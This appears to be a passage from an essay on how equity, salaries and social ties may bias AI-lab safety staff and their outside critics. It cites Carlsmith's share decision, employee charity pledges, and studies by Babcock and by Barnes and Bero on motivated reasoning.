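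Coxon gave up shares he hadn't yet earned, while Kokotajlo risked losing shares he had already earned to keep the right to criticise OpenAI. These choices are strong evidence that both men mean what they say, but not that they are right about the danger. People who stay have fewer ways to prove their sincerity, because outsiders can't distinguish someone who would do the job for a tenth of the pay from someone who is there for the money.

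After Carlsmith announced his move, another reader asked why he felt comfortable accepting equity. The reader thought someone evaluating Claude's character should make sure they wouldn't lose a fortune by concluding that further training was unsafe. An evaluator with $5 million in equity would lose $500,000 if their report delayed a launch and the share price fell by 10%.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, but said there was too much money at stake to turn it down casually. He could donate some of it, and he also cared about his own security, his family and his freedom to choose later jobs. He decided to take the shares for now and reconsider once he knew the job better. In the meantime he would try to arrange his life so that he would be comfortable leaving or seeing the shares lose value. He already owned shares in public companies that depend on AI, so declining Anthropic's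 wouldn't have removed the conflict entirely.

He also considered what the rule should be for safety staff in general. If they refused equity and got nothing in return, they would earn far less than their colleagues in capabilities, and researchers who care about both safety and money might then choose capabilities work. Paying safety staff the same total in cash would avoid this, although people can also fear losing a large salary.

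Another Anthropic employee defended keeping their shares, saying they had never noticed money affecting their judgement when they argued for measures that would cost the company. A critic replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to trust their account, but thought the shares biased them much less than their colleagues, a secure high-status job and the pleasure of having inside knowledge.

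The same employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half their equity to charity. The employee said that Anthropic matches pledges from relatively early staff three to one, on up to half their equity. If such a person owns $10 million in shares and pledges half, charities stand to receive $5 million from the employee and $15 million from the company. If the share price halved and the match fell with it, charities would lose $10 million. Giving money away weakens the selfish motive to protect the company, but an employee who expects the donations to save lives could be even more reluctant to hurt it than one who wants to keep the money.

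Owning shares also affects whether other people believe a warning. One commenter thought a shareholder might be more persuasive inside the company, because they could tell colleagues that they too would lose money if the company were more cautious. Many people outside the company already suspect that talk of extinction is good for business, so they are more likely to believe a warning from someone with nothing invested. The case for paying in cash is therefore strongest for employees who have to convince the public of their judgments about whether a model is safe.

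### How a job can shape beliefs

Motivated reasoning means reaching a convenient conclusion while believing one has weighed the evidence fairly. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues tested how easily a role can cause it. They assigned people to act as plaintiff or defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident. Both sides read the same testimony and guessed what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy. They then tried to negotiate a settlement.

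When participants learned their role before reading the testimony, the plaintiffs guessed about $18,500 more than the defendants on average, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned it only after reading, the gap was about $7,000, and 6% of pairs failed to settle. The researchers had decided who learned their role before reading, so the difference is good evidence that having a side changed how people read the testimony.

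This gives some support to Carlsmith's precaution of publishing his main views before he joined Anthropic. A graduate who goes straight to a lab and first thinks seriously about AI risk there is more like the participants who learned their role first. But the participants played their roles for about an hour, for small sums, while a lab employee may hold the job for years and keeps reading new evidence.

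*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The industry's money may have changed some authors' minds, but the industry could also have sought out authors who already agreed with it. The same uncertainty applies to frontier labs, because people who find the race argument convincing are more likely to take a job at one.

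Neither study can show that a particular person is rationalising. Ten reviews by authors without tobacco ties reached the industry's conclusion, and two by authors with ties rejected it. Carlsmith could be biased and still be right that his job does good.

Lab pessimists also differ from the tobacco authors, who denied the danger. Hubinger's belief that his company's technology could kill everyone is inconvenient for him, but it is convenient to believe that he still makes the world safer by working there. This is a reason to be more sceptical when insiders say their jobs do good than when they say AI is dangerous.

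### The critics' incentives

Employers, reputations and friends can also influence people outside the labs. Someone who works for a group campaigning for a halt might lose their job and some of their friends if they decided that Anthropic was making the world safer. Yoshua Bengio urged researchers to leave the labs and, in the same essay, said his own nonprofit needed more people. The supporters of a ban who asked readers to praise outspoken insiders and distrust quiet ones were offering social rewards for agreeing with them. During the argument over Christiano's appointment, one reader complained that forum users were approving of sweeping attacks on the rival camp that had little evidence behind them.

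The critics usually have much less money at stake. One commenter put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers at about $550,000 a year in 2025, and few campaigners can expect anything close to that. But if colleagues influence people more than money does, as the Anthropic employee with the charity pledge believed, critics are not much less prone to bias. It is convenient for them to believe that safety research at a lab achieves nothing, because that would mean they were right to refuse such jobs. Some outsiders also have a reason to soften their criticism, since evaluators need the labs' cooperation and researchers may want a job there later.

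The 2025 appeal asked people considering joining a lab how surprised they would be to find, years later, that they had just got along with everyone and hadn't pushed as hard as they intended. Its supporters could ask themselves the same question about spending those years campaigning among people who already agreed with them.
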